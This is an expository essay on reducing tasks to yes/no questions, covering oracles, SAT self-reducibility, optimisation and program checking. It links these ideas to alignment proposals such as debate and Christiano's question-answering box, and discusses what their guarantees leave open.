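# Reducing every task to answering questions: what the formal result shows and what it leaves hard

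## What it means to reduce a task to questions

In the theory of computation, a reduction is a procedure that solves one problem by asking questions of a solver for another. Computer scientists use reductions to compare how hard problems are. AI alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, have borrowed the idea because if every task can be reduced to answering questions, then a person who can get good answers can get help with any task.

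Planning a trip shows how a task can be rewritten as questions. A saleswoman in Toronto has to visit Kingston, Ottawa, Sudbury, Timmins and Kapuskasing once each and return home, spending no more than $900 on fares. She needs an itinerary, not just a yes or no. Suppose she can ask yes/no questions of someone who knows every fare and never makes a mistake. She first asks whether any round trip fits the budget. If one does, she asks whether such a trip can start with Kingston, then, if not, with Ottawa, and so on until she has the first stop. She then finds each later stop in the same way. There are 120 possible orders, but she needs at most eleven answers to find one that fits the budget or learn that none does.

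The thesis is that anyone can rewrite a task as questions in this way if its result can be written down and its standard of success is clear. The difficulty of the task remains, but it now lies in choosing the questions and judging the answers. The saleswoman's early questions, for example, each concern a great many itineraries at once, and somebody had to know to ask them.

### The terms

Determining whether a round trip for $900 exists is a decision problem, because the answer is yes or no. *Computational Complexity Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general version, the travelling-salesman problem, in which the input is a list of cities, the distances between them and a budget. Calculating the cost of a particular itinerary is a function problem, which has exactly one right answer because the answer is the value of a function. Finding an itinerary within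 the budget is a search problem, in which any object that meets a condition is a right answer, and there may be several.

Goldreich (2008), in *P, NP, and NP-Completeness*, defines a search problem by a relation R, a set of pairs (x, y) in which y is a valid solution to the instance x. R(x) is the set of all solutions to x. A function f solves the search problem if f(x) belongs to R(x) whenever x has a solution, and is a special "no solution" symbol otherwise. Goldreich remarks that most people would find search problems more natural than decision problems, since they look for solutions more often than they ask whether solutions exist. Theorists mostly write about decision problems anyway, because those are simpler to state.

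Complexity theory rates a method by how its number of steps grows with the length of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if, on inputs of length n, its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Adding up the fares on an itinerary takes polynomial time. Trying every order of the towns takes longer than that, since five towns have 120 orders and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Polynomial time is only a rough stand-in for "feasible" (a method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would be useless), but Goldreich gives two reasons for using it. First, sums, products and compositions of polynomials are also polynomials, so a method built from feasible parts is feasible too. Second, experience so far suggests that natural problems with a polynomial-time method also have a reasonably fast one.

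P is the class of decision problems that some method can solve in polynomial time. Deciding whether two numbers share a common factor is in P because Euclid's algorithm does it in polynomial time. NP is the class of decision problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time method can check. The budget question is in NP because a suitable itinerary proves that the answer is yes, and the saleswoman can check it by adding up the fares. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, which may take a painstaking search to assemble but can be checked by looking at whether the pieces fit.

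PSPACE is the class of decision problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the method takes. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A machine can work through every line of play one at a time, reusing the same memory. P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Theorists widely believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved even that P differs from PSPACE.

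The questions are answered by an oracle. Turing (1938), in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, imagined "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems; a kind of oracle", and said nothing more about its nature except that it could not be a machine. In current usage, an oracle is an imagined device that answers any question of a stated kind in one step, for instance any budget question about any set of towns. The machine that consults it writes a question on a special tape and then reads the reply there. Goldreich stresses that the machine's running time includes only its own steps, with each reply counted as one step.

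Problem A reduces to problem B if some polynomial-time procedure can solve A when given an oracle for B. The same procedure must work with any function that solves B as its oracle. This matters when B is a search problem, because two valid solvers may return different answers, such as two different itineraries, and the procedure must handle either. Hadzilacos (2025) gives an example in the lecture notes *Reductions*. Anyone who knows the way from Toronto to Kapuskasing can reduce driving from Toronto to Ogoki to driving from Kapuskasing to Ogoki.

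### What a reduction proves

A reduction proves that if the right answers are available, the procedure solves the task. Hadzilacos compares this to writing a program that calls somebody else's library. The program is correct provided the library works as advertised, and the programmer is not to blame if it doesn't.

Nothing in the proof bounds what the answers cost. Suppose the procedure takes at most p(n) steps on an input of length n. It can then ask at most p(n) questions, none of them longer than p(n) symbols. Now replace the oracle with a real method that takes at most q(m) steps on a question of length up to m. The whole computation takes at most about

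p(n) + p(n) · q(p(n))

steps. If p and q are both polynomials, so is the total, and this is why reductions are useful for building fast algorithms. If q grows exponentially, so does the bound, however brisk the procedure looked when every answer cost one step.

A problem can be reduced to questions without becoming any easier to solve. In the extreme case, a procedure has an oracle for the very problem it is meant to solve, so it asks one question, "what is the solution?", and copies out the reply. The procedure is correct because a valid oracle returns a valid solution, and it is fast as long as the solution is short enough to copy. Every problem therefore reduces to itself, a property theorists call reflexivity. The saleswoman can get an itinerary this way, but no part of the planning has become easier. The procedure works even for problems that no machine can solve, such as determining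 whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, because the definition puts no limit on the oracle's powers.

So the existence of a reduction alone tells us very little. It becomes informative when the questions differ from the task in a way that matters, for example because a fast method for answering them already exists, or because each answer must be yes or no.

Hadzilacos also points out that a reduction can show what is impossible. If a road leads from Toronto to Kapuskasing but none leads from Toronto to Ogoki, then none leads from Kapuskasing to Ogoki. Similarly, if a polynomial-time procedure reduces a task to questions of some kind, and the task has no polynomial-time method, then no polynomial-time method answers those questions. So when a hard task is reduced to questions, the questions must be hard to answer or hard to choose, or there must be a great many of them.

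### Encoding, number and trust

"Every task reduces to questions" can mean several things, and a proof of one reading is easy to mistake for a proof of another.

On the weakest reading, the sentence means that every task can be encoded as questions whose right answers determine a result. Proving this requires a rule that turns the task into questions, a rule that turns the answers into a result, and a proof that right answers give a right result. Once the task has a specification, this is close to true by definition. Goldreich writes that "the answer to any fully specified question is implicit in the question itself", and that computation only makes it explicit. But full specification is a demanding requirement. "Plan a trip that she will enjoy" does not define which trips count as solutions, and until somebody does, there is no set R(x) to search.

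The encoding also needs a matching oracle, and no single oracle of Turing's sort is enough for every task. *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* gives the proof. Suppose a machine with a given oracle could tell, for any machine with the same oracle, whether it goes on printing 0s and 1s for ever. One could then list all the machines that do, and build a new one with the same oracle whose nth digit is the opposite of the nth digit printed by the nth machine on the list. The new machine also prints for ever, so it is on the list, say in Kth place. Its Kth digit must then be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. So for any such oracle, there are questions about the machines that use it that those machines cannot answer.

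A stronger reading is that a feasible number of questions is enough. Showing this requires counting the questions needed in the worst case, as a function of the length of the input. Suppose the saleswoman now wants the cheapest trip, and knows only that it costs less than $10,000. She could ask whether there is a trip for nothing, then for at most one cent, then for at most two, and so on, which could take a million questions. Or she could ask whether there is a trip for less than $5,000 and keep halving the range with each answer, which takes twenty. Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, explains that a cost can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it, so halving takes polynomial time but counting upwards does not. Both procedures ask the same oracle questions of the same form, and differ only in which questions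 they choose.

The reading that people usually care about is trust, meaning that somebody can obtain the answers and has good reason to believe them. No reduction establishes this by itself, including the one-question reduction, which easily passes the other two tests. For a mathematical problem, trust requires a method of answering, with a proof that the method is correct and a bound on its running time. Without such a method, evidence attached to each answer may be enough. A yes to the budget question can come with an itinerary whose total the saleswoman can check, but as far as anyone knows, there is no comparably short evidence for a no.

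When a person or a trained model gives the answers, past accuracy may be the only evidence that they are right, and small error rates add up. If each of the saleswoman's eleven answers has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, all eleven are right about 90 per cent of the time. For a task that takes a thousand questions, the chance that every answer is right is about 1 in 23,000. Some procedures can tolerate a few wrong answers, but the basic definition of a reduction does not require this.

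### From Turing's interrogator to alignment research

The idea that questions can cover nearly everything is older than most of this theory. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator types questions to hidden players and tries to work out which is the machine. Turing wrote that the question-and-answer method seems suitable for introducing "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". The sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess position. The answer to the chess question, "What do you play?", is a move, so an action is given as an answer.

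Turing was defending a test, though, and he made it general by leaving things out. The rules of the game make beauty and speed in a race irrelevant, and the interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations. His claim therefore covers only what can be encoded as text and sent through a teleprinter. The same paper argues that one digital computer, suitably programmed, can do the work of all the others, "considerations of speed apart", so it also leaves open how many steps the work would take. One of the paper's sample answers is a small warning about trusting the replies. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds and gives 105621, when the correct sum is 105721.

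Nearly seventy years later, alignment researchers adopted question answering as their standard setting. Amplification and debate both start with it. In amplification, a person answers a question with help from copies of a model, which answer subquestions. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge. Irving and colleagues introduce debate for questions before turning to other kinds of task. They also use the complexity classes as a scale for human supervision. P stands for tasks a person can do, and NP for tasks whose results a person can only check. They call the complexity arguments only analogies and do not expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE.

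One of the paper's examples, the question "Where should I go on vacation?", is an everyday case of the one-question reduction. The system replies "Alaska", and a person who sees only that answer has no obvious way to tell whether a better one exists.

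## Turning outputs and actions into yes/no questions

The usual computer code for text uses eight bits per letter, so the answer "Alaska" takes 48 bits. Someone who could ask only yes/no questions could still get this answer by asking whether the first bit is a 1, then whether the second is, and so on through the last bit, but none of the replies would help show that Alaska was a good choice.

### Long outputs

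The same procedure works for any function problem, because each input has exactly one right output. Let f be a function whose outputs are strings of bits. The related decision problem is to determine, given an input x and a position i, whether bit i of f(x) equals 1. A second question, whether f(x) has at least i bits, shows where to stop. Asking both questions at each position in turn gives an output of m bits after 2m + 1 questions, or after m if every output has the same length. The procedure is correct because the right answers to the bit questions, in order, are the bits of f(x).

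If the length of the output grows only polynomially with the length of the input, so does the number of questions. The reduction also works in the other direction, since anyone who can compute f(x) can read off any bit of it. Splitting the output into bits therefore doesn't make the function easier, because if either problem has a polynomial-time method, both do.

The correct total of the sum that Turing's imaginary respondent got wrong is 105,721. In binary this is 11001110011111001, so seventeen yes/no questions, one for each bit, are enough to retrieve it. A wrong answer about the last bit changes the total by 1, while a wrong answer about the first changes it by 65,536. An error rate alone therefore doesn't show how much harm the errors do.

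All seventeen questions are about the same string, so a person can write them down beforehand and ask them in any order. This would fail for a search problem with several solutions, because the answers might combine bits from different solutions into a string that matches none of them.

Individual bits are also very hard to judge. Irving and colleagues consider a request for a 100-page summary of how effective quantitative easing has been. At 3,000 characters a page, the summary is 2.4 million bits long. Anyone answering the question about bit 1,000,000 in effect has to compose the summary first, and a judge who sees the answer "1" learns nothing about economics from it.

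They handle long answers by having each debater commit to a complete answer at the start. The debaters then reveal small parts of either answer as they argue, and the judge reads only those parts. They also see a safety benefit, because if debate works as they hope, one debater can warn the judge that the other's answer is harmful while most of it is still hidden.

They treat oversized questions the same way. For "What is the best article about cats?", which covers the whole internet, a debater can show the judge part of a web page. The method depends on the revealed part being genuine. Debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin.

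### One question per action

The saleswoman can write out an itinerary before she leaves home. If trains run late or sell out, she needs something more flexible, a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for everything that might have happened so far. Langford and Zadrozny (2005), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning Performance to Classification Performance*, define a policy as a function. Its input is the history of observations, actions and rewards, plus the latest observation, and its output is an action. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains such policies to collect reward.)

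If there are two possible actions, the output is one bit, so each decision is one yes/no question. If there are more, we can number the actions in binary and ask about each digit, so ten questions are enough to pick one action from a thousand. But nobody can write all the questions for a series of actions in advance, because the questions about the second action have to include whatever happened after the first.

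For the same reason, Irving and colleagues need one debate per action when a system performs a task such as operating a robot. To save human time, they suggest training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can act without holding debates. A debater may carry information over from earlier debates, but this does not change optimal play, since one side's gain is the other's loss. Their experiments tested only one of these extensions, the one for oversized questions.

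It is less clear what makes an answer right. Whether the saleswoman should catch the early train depends on what she will do when she arrives. If she is going to waste the afternoon, she gains nothing by arriving early. Langford and Zadrozny raise this as an open issue for any attempt to treat actions as labels, asking whether later errors should change which earlier decisions count as correct. A definition of the right action has to specify who makes the later decisions, and how well.

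### Christiano's question-answering box

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate paper, worked out a definition in *Safe AI from question-answering*, a post on the online encyclopedia Arbital. He imagines a box that answers yes/no questions and considers whether one could use it to build an efficient autonomous agent aligned with human values.

Christiano makes two assumptions about the box. The first is that it never answers predictably worse than some reference human, meaning we wouldn't expect the human to guess right more often on any distribution of questions. The box may still be wrong often on questions the human would also get wrong. The second assumption is that the box's language is at least as expressive as mathematical notation. Christiano works with the worst box that meets both assumptions, which takes a mathematical statement and returns a probability. A box that understood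 English would make the problem easier.

The agent built on the box acts one bit at a time. Before each action, it asks the box the same question: "If the user considered my situation at great length ... which decision would they think ..." It then takes the action to which the box assigns the higher probability. Christiano considers the restriction to single bits minor, since any message can be written in binary.

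A mathematical box cannot take undefined phrases like "the user", so Christiano describes how to replace each with a definition in three steps.

1. The user becomes a mapping from inputs to outputs. The designers supply examples of what the user does and specify how to learn a model from them. Nobody could use the specification to find the model efficiently, but it still picks one out, much as "the 10¹⁰⁰th prime" picks out a number that nobody has computed.
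2. "Considered my situation at great length" becomes a simple interactive environment in which the modelled user deliberates. The deliberation may be extremely long. The user may grow smarter, simulate a whole civilisation, develop new branches of science and trace the consequences of each option. Nobody ever runs any of this, and the box only has to estimate how it would come out.
3. The user finally outputs 0 or 1, and the right answer to the question is whatever the user outputs.

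The user can do anything in the last step, even direct the agent to rewrite its own code. For the proof, however, Christiano assumes a simplified rule. The user gives every outcome a utility between 0 and 1, then chooses between the two actions at random so that the difference between their probabilities equals the difference between their utilities. If action 1 would lead to a utility of 0.6 and action 0 to 0.5, the user outputs 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 with probability 0.45.

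After thinking for the equivalent of many lifetimes, the user tosses a weighted coin to settle which answer is right. The weighting makes the better answer more likely to be right by exactly the amount of utility at stake, so each decision counts in proportion to its stakes. The utility of an action is the utility that would result if the agent took that action and then made the later decisions itself, as it actually would.

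If an agent has a memory, its question must also include its current state, and further questions of the same kind can determine how to update that state after each observation. The deliberating user must then weigh all the situations compatible with that state. Christiano sets this complication aside.

### The theorem and its proof

Let A be the agent and B any other AI. The theorem is that if B would achieve higher expected utility than A, by the user's judgement after deliberation, then running B produces a distribution of questions that B is more likely than A to answer correctly. Christiano concludes that nobody can get a better outcome without also building a better question-answerer, provided that the deliberation captures what the user values.

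Let B be the reference human. If the human would do better than A in A's place, then running the human would yield questions that the human can be expected to answer better than the box. The first assumption rules that out, so the agent does at least as well as the human would, in expectation, but this argument doesn't show how much better.

Christiano gives the proof in three sentences, and it is easier to follow with some notation. Suppose there are T decisions. Let U(k) be the expected utility when B makes the first k decisions and A makes the rest, so that U(0) is A's utility and U(T) is B's. Then

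U(T) − U(0) = [U(1) − U(0)] + [U(2) − U(1)] + … + [U(T) − U(T − 1)]

because every utility in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum.

The kth bracket compares two runs that differ only in who makes the kth decision. In both runs, B makes all the earlier decisions and A makes all the later ones. The bracket is therefore the utility at stake in question k, and by the user's rule it is also the amount by which B's chance of being right on that question exceeds A's. These accuracy gaps add up to the whole gap in utility. If B gets more utility, the sum is positive, so B is more likely than A to be right on a question drawn at random from the T that B faces.

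With two decisions, there are three runs to compare.

| First decision | Second decision | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.5 |
| B | A | 0.6 |
| B | B | 0.9 |

On the first question, B's chance of being right exceeds A's by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, so B is right 55 per cent of the time and A 45 per cent. On the second, the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so B is right 65 per cent of the time and A 35 per cent. The gaps add up to 0.4, which is how much more B earns than A, and average 0.2 per question.

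### The same sum in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has a standard result of the same shape, the performance-difference lemma. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* attributes it to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, and adds that it was already implicit in earlier analyses. The lemma uses the notion of an action's advantage over a policy. This is what one gains by taking the action once and then following the policy, compared with following the policy from the start. For T decisions, the lemma is

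V(B) − V(A) = the sum, over t from 1 to T, of the expected advantage over A of B's action at step t

where V is the expected total reward and the expectation is over the situations that B reaches. The textbook proves a version for endless sequences of decisions in which later rewards count for less. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) has a version for a fixed number of steps, which is closer to Christiano's setting. Both proofs rely on a telescoping sum. In the two-step case, the advantages are 0.1 and 0.3, the same numbers as before. What Christiano adds is the user's weighted coin, which turns an advantage, measured in utility, into a difference in the chance of answering a question correctly.

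The lemma makes it clearer than the theorem does that the questions come from situations B reaches, not those A reaches. Suppose a tester runs A and collects the two questions it meets. The first question is the same for both agents, so the tester finds the gap of 0.1. The second comes from the situation A's first action led to, where A may choose perfectly well. A's larger weakness, worth 0.3, shows up only after B's first action, so the tester could miss three-quarters of the difference between the two agents.

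Langford and Zadrozny prove a similar identity with the order reversed. They compare a learned policy with the best possible one, let the learned policy make the earlier decisions, and assume perfect play afterwards. Suppose B is the best possible policy and A's first action followed by B's second earns 0.7. The gaps are 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, which still add up to 0.4. Here, the questions come from situations the learned policy reaches, so a tester can collect them by running it. But the right answers now depend on perfect play, which is usually unavailable.

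A human expert can stand in for perfect play in some cases, but this takes a lot of work. Langford and Zadrozny estimate that the work grows with the number of examples per step, times the number of actions, times the square of the number of steps. The number of steps is squared because the human must guide the policy through a whole run for each step it has to learn. With 1,000 steps, two actions and one example per step, that is on the order of two million guided steps. They are careful not to claim that reinforcement learning is just classification, which means sorting inputs under labels. A learner that knows which predictions to make may still not know which past action to credit for a later reward.

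### Small gaps over many decisions

The accuracy gaps look large when there are only two decisions. If the agents instead make 1,000 decisions and B's utility is 0.1 higher than A's, the gaps still add up to 0.1, so they average 0.0001 per question. A might be right 70.00 per cent of the time and B 70.01 per cent, yet B's utility would be higher by a tenth of the full range from 0 to 1.

Such a gap would be hard to find with ordinary testing. If a tester scored the two agents on separate random samples and each was right about half the time, each sample would need around 200 million questions for the gap to be twice its standard error. The gap might instead come from one decision out of the thousand, where B is right 55 per cent of the time and A 45 per cent. Only a tester who already knew which decision to look at could detect that easily.

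So the theorem guarantees little unless the box is very good. Over a long run of decisions, "never predictably worse than a human" has to hold to within about a hundredth of a percentage point on the questions that the human would face.

The weighted coin also gives a stronger guarantee than most ways of scoring answers. Langford and Zadrozny consider ordinary yes/no classifiers, which earn the same credit for a right answer whatever the stakes. They can guarantee only that the loss at each step is at most 4√(e·c), where e is the classifier's excess error rate and c is the total of what each available action would lose compared with the best one. If e is 0.0001 and c is 1, the bound is 0.04, or 400 times the error rate. Actual losses may be much smaller, but a low error rate by itself is far less reassuring than it seems.

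### Christiano's doubts about the deliberation

The theorem holds whatever the deliberating user decides, so if the deliberation went badly, the agent would pursue the bad result just as effectively. Christiano therefore argues that the one major problem lies in the deliberation, and he describes several aspects of it.

Nobody can test whether the definition is reasonable, because the deliberation can't be run. The imagined user's experiences would also be completely unlike everyday life, and that user might come to differ from the real one. Christiano gives the example of a user who becomes convinced, in a sense correctly, that they are inside a simulation, and starts to behave erratically.

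There is also no training data showing what the user would conclude after such a deliberation. The box would have to learn from questions whose answers people know and generalize to this one, which Christiano says may or may not happen. This leads him to worry more generally that a question-answering box may not be the kind of AI people end up with, because many approaches work by finding and exploiting strategies that succeed in practice.

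Christiano finds these problems troubling but doesn't think they rule out the approach. He expects that a failed system would probably be harmless and simply not work, and he thinks success is more likely than a harmful failure. He gives no argument for this ranking, and the simulation example counts against it, because a box that correctly predicted an erratic user would produce an agent that acts on erratic instructions. The lack of training data seems the more serious problem, since by the arithmetic above a useful box must be very accurate on exactly the questions for which nobody can supply a checked answer. Christiano takes the objections as a reason to look for designs that train an AI on the same kind of problem it will later have to solve.

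### Question answering as a format

In more practical work, researchers in language processing were also recasting all sorts of tasks as question answering by the late 2010s. *QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of the resulting datasets, gives the example of machine translation, which becomes "What is the translation of X into German?" Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) argue in *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?* that question answering is a format for posing problems to a machine, not a task in itself. For example, "What is 2 + 3?" and "Who killed JFK?" are both questions but otherwise have little in common.

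They propose testing a dataset by replacing each question with a number. If the task stays essentially the same, it never required understanding the questions. A dataset that pairs every sentence with "What's the sentiment?" fails completely, since one number could replace every question. Elaborate questions about the objects in a picture pass the test, because their meaning depends on how their parts fit together.

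Gardner and colleagues still see good uses for the question format. People naturally ask questions when they want information, and questions are a flexible way to probe what a system has understood about a text or an image. They are more doubtful about using the format to share learning between tasks. They cite a 2018 attempt to train one model on translation, summarisation, sentiment analysis and other tasks, all posed as questions. In most cases, the model did worse than models trained on each task separately. That result is out of date, since general-purpose language models now routinely handle all of these tasks through one text interface. The point about formats still holds, because translation and arithmetic remain different problems even when they share an interface.

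They also caution against reducing answers to yes or no. One can always turn a claim into a question with the answer yes, no or maybe, but it is hard to go the other way without losing information. A model also learns more from each example when the range of possible answers is larger. Asking for an answer bit by bit does preserve the information, but it requires a great many questions.

By the number test, the questions in this section are mostly a matter of format. "Is bit i of f(x) equal to 1?" is the number i attached to the input x. Christiano's agent asks the box the same question before every action, and only the situation changes. A designer could let "1" stand for that whole question, and the box would have exactly as much to work out.

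## Finding a solution with yes/no answers

A search problem may have many solutions. A fixed list of questions about bits can therefore fail, because the answers may describe different solutions. Choosing questions whose answers all describe the same solution takes more care.

The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a formula that combines variables using "and", "or" and "not", where each variable is either 1 (true) or 0 (false). The decision problem is whether any assignment of values makes the formula true. The search problem is to find such an assignment or report that there is none. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible assignments, but someone with an oracle for the decision problem can find a solution with 101 questions.

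### The reduction for SAT

Let F be a formula with variables x₁ to xₙ. The procedure has three steps.

1. Ask whether F is satisfiable. If the answer is no, report that there is no solution and stop.
2. Replace x₁ with 0 throughout F and ask whether the resulting formula is satisfiable. If the answer is yes, keep x₁ = 0. If it is no, set x₁ = 1.
3. Leave x₁ at its chosen value and do the same for x₂, then for x₃, and so on up to xₙ.

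Hadzilacos proves that this works using an invariant, a statement that remains true throughout the procedure. The invariant is that F, with the values chosen so far filled in, is satisfiable. This holds at the start because the oracle has just answered yes. Now suppose it holds just before the procedure chooses a value for xᵢ. If the oracle answers yes for xᵢ = 0, the procedure picks 0 and the formula is still satisfiable. If the oracle answers no, the formula still has a solution, and every solution has xᵢ = 1, so the procedure can pick 1 without asking again. After the last choice there are no variables left, so the formula is either true or false. Since it is satisfiable, it must be true, and the chosen values are a solution.

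*Lecture Notes 4* (Bun, 2023) counts n + 1 questions, one at the start and one for each variable. A procedure that learns about the formula only from the answers needs at least that many. This is because n yes/no answers can form at most 2ⁿ sequences, but there are 2ⁿ + 1 possible outputs, counting "no solution", and each is the only right output for some formula.

The procedure must write out a version of the formula for each question, so its own running time grows at most with the square of the formula's length. This may be hard to improve much. Naik, Regan and Sivakumar showed that if a reduction for SAT ran in quasi-linear time, which grows only slightly faster than the length of the input, every problem in NP could be solved far faster than by any known method. They therefore consider such a reduction unlikely.

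### A formula with two solutions

Let F be the formula

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃).

Its only solutions are 010 and 101, where the digits are the values of x₁, x₂ and x₃. The procedure finds 010 in four questions.

| Question | Answer | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Is F satisfiable? | Yes | Continue |
| Is it satisfiable with x₁ = 0? | Yes | x₁ = 0 |
| With x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0? | No | x₂ = 1 |
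| With x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0? | Yes | x₃ = 0 |

Asking about each variable separately to save time can fail even if every answer is correct, because the answers may be about different solutions. Suppose we ask whether some solution has x₁ = 0, then ask the same about x₂ and x₃. All three answers are yes, but combining them gives 000, which is not a solution because it makes the first bracket false. The solution 010 has x₁ = 0 and x₃ = 0, while the solution 101 has x₂ = 0.

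Each question therefore has to include the choices already made, as the saleswoman's did when she looked for her second stop. She has to wait for each answer before she can write the next question. Karp, Upfal and Wigderson (1985) asked whether a faster, parallel process could replace this sequence in *Are Search and Decision Problems Computationally Equivalent?*.

Because the procedure tries 0 first, it always finds the numerically smallest solution. If it tried 1 first, it would find 101, again in four questions. The oracle doesn't influence which solution the procedure finds, because each yes/no question has only one right answer.

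### Self-reducibility

After the first question, the procedure asks only about formulas with fewer variables than F. In *The Power of Self-Reducibility*, Hemaspaandra (2019) calls a problem self-reducible if any instance can be easily settled using answers to smaller instances of the same problem. The paper traces the idea to work by Schnorr in 1976 and by Meyer and Paterson in 1979. SAT is self-reducible because F is satisfiable if and only if at least one of the formulas obtained by setting x₁ = 0 or x₁ = 1 in F is satisfiable.

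Without an oracle, applying this rule to a SAT formula with 100 variables would mean splitting it into two formulas, then four, and eventually 2¹⁰⁰, which would take far too long. An oracle avoids this because each answer shows which branch to follow.

We can also find a solution with a device that takes two formulas and picks one, always picking a satisfiable one if either is satisfiable. We give it F with x₁ = 0 and F with x₁ = 1, keep the formula it picks, then do the same with x₂ and each remaining variable. If F is satisfiable, at least one formula in each pair is too, so the device always picks a satisfiable one. After n comparisons, all n variables have values, and we check whether they satisfy F. If they don't, F has no solution. A polynomial-time method for making these picks would therefore prove that P equals NP. Hemaspaandra credits this theorem to Alan Selman and sees it as strong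 evidence that no such method exists.

### From SAT to other problems

The bit-by-bit method also works for every NP-complete problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time procedure can translate any instance of any NP problem into an instance of it with the same yes/no answer. SAT and the general form of the saleswoman's budget problem are both NP-complete.

Katz (2011) gives the proof in *Lecture 3*. Solutions to an NP-complete problem L can be written as strings of bits. The prefix question is whether a given string of opening bits can be extended to a full solution of a given instance. This question is in NP, since anyone can check a completed solution. Because L is NP-complete, every prefix question translates into an ordinary question about L, which the oracle for L can answer. The procedure can therefore choose the bits one at a time, as it does for SAT.

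Suppose the saleswoman's oracle accepts only a table of one-way fares and a budget, so she can't ask directly about trips that go to Kingston first. She can translate the question by hand if she gives the oracle a table in which the fare from Toronto to every town except Kingston is $901. Any trip that costs no more than $900 must then go to Kingston first.

The table she submits covers as many towns as before, so her new question is no smaller than the old one. Size matters here because writers use "self-reducible" in two senses. Hadzilacos and Katz apply it to any problem whose search version reduces to its decision version, which includes every NP-complete problem. Hemaspaandra's definition requires smaller instances, and a translated question may well be longer than the original. A general theorem in Faliszewski and Ogihara's *On the Autoreducibility of Functions* (2008) implies that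 P would equal NP if every NP-complete problem were self-reducible by way of shorter instances. The translation may be unavailable for problems in NP that are not NP-complete, and for some of them yes/no answers probably do not give a solution efficiently.

### Finding the best solution

When solutions differ in value and we want the best one, the decision question becomes "Is there a solution of value at least k?" The answer is yes for every k up to the best value and no for every k above it. Binary search, the halving method the saleswoman used for costs, finds where the answer changes. If values are whole numbers from 0 to M, this takes log₂(M + 1) questions, rounded up. The procedure then fixes k at the best value and chooses bits as before, asking each time whether the bits chosen so far can be extended to a solution of value at least k.

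Suppose we want the solution of F with the most 1s, and already know that F is satisfiable. We first ask whether F has a solution with at least two 1s, and the answer is yes. We then ask whether it has one with at least three, and the answer is no, so the maximum is two. Next we fix the variables one at a time, considering only solutions with at least two 1s. We ask whether any has x₁ = 0, and the answer is no, so x₁ = 1. We ask whether any has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the answer is yes, so we set x₂ = 0. Finally, we ask whether any has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0, and the answer is no, so x₃ = 1. The solution is 101, found with five questions after the one about satisfiability.

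The University of Toronto's *Search and Optimization Problems* (2015) applies the idea to cliques. In a network of people, a clique is a group who all know one another. Once the procedure has found the size k of the largest clique, it goes through the people one at a time, using a yes/no question to test whether the network would still contain a clique of size k without that person. If so, it removes that person permanently. Anyone it keeps must belong to every clique of size k that remains, so the people left at the end form one such clique.

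Here too, each question has to take account of earlier choices. Suppose Ann and Ben know each other, Cat and Dan know each other, and nobody else is acquainted. The largest clique is a pair, and removing any one person still leaves a pair. Someone who asked about each person separately would therefore remove everybody. The procedure removes Ann and Ben in turn, then has to keep Cat and Dan.

The procedure in the Toronto notes finds the size k by asking about every size in turn, which takes 1,000 questions for a network of 1,000 people. Binary search takes ten. Finding the members takes another 1,000 questions either way, so binary search cuts the total from 2,000 to 1,010.

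### When the oracle makes a mistake

Suppose the oracle gets just one of the four questions about F wrong and answers any others correctly.

| Wrong answer | Output | Result of checking |
|---|---|---|
| "No" to whether F is satisfiable | No solution | Nothing to check |
| "No" to x₁ = 0 | 101 | Valid solution |
| "Yes" to x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | 001 | First bracket is false |
| "No" to x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 | 011 | Third bracket is false |

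Anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, without trusting the oracle, by putting its values into the original formula. This check always exposes a false yes, because once the chosen values rule out every solution, later answers can't restore one and the final assignment must fail. A false no about one of the variables does no harm if another solution remains, as in the second row. If none remains, the final check shows that something went wrong.

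If the oracle falsely answers "unsatisfiable" to the first question, however, the procedure stops without producing anything to check, so an oracle that answered no to everything would never fail this test. As with the saleswoman's budget question, nobody knows of short evidence that would always support a true no.

A false no can also make an optimisation return a solution that isn't the best. If the oracle wrongly answers no when asked whether F has a solution with at least two 1s, the procedure takes the best value to be one and returns 010. The check then confirms that 010 is a solution with one 1, but it can't show that a better solution exists.

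Asking more questions can sometimes expose an error. If the oracle answers that F is satisfiable but that neither F with x₁ = 0 nor F with x₁ = 1 is, at least one of the three answers is wrong. But an oracle whose wrong answers are consistent with each other would pass this test, so a dependable check has to be designed for the particular problem.

### Program checking

*Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) began the formal study of such tests. A checker for a problem is a polynomial-time procedure that can toss coins. It receives an input x and a program P that supposedly solves the problem, and it may run P on other inputs as well.

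- If P is right on every input, the checker accepts P's answer on x with probability at least 2/3.
- If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker accepts it with probability less than 1/3.

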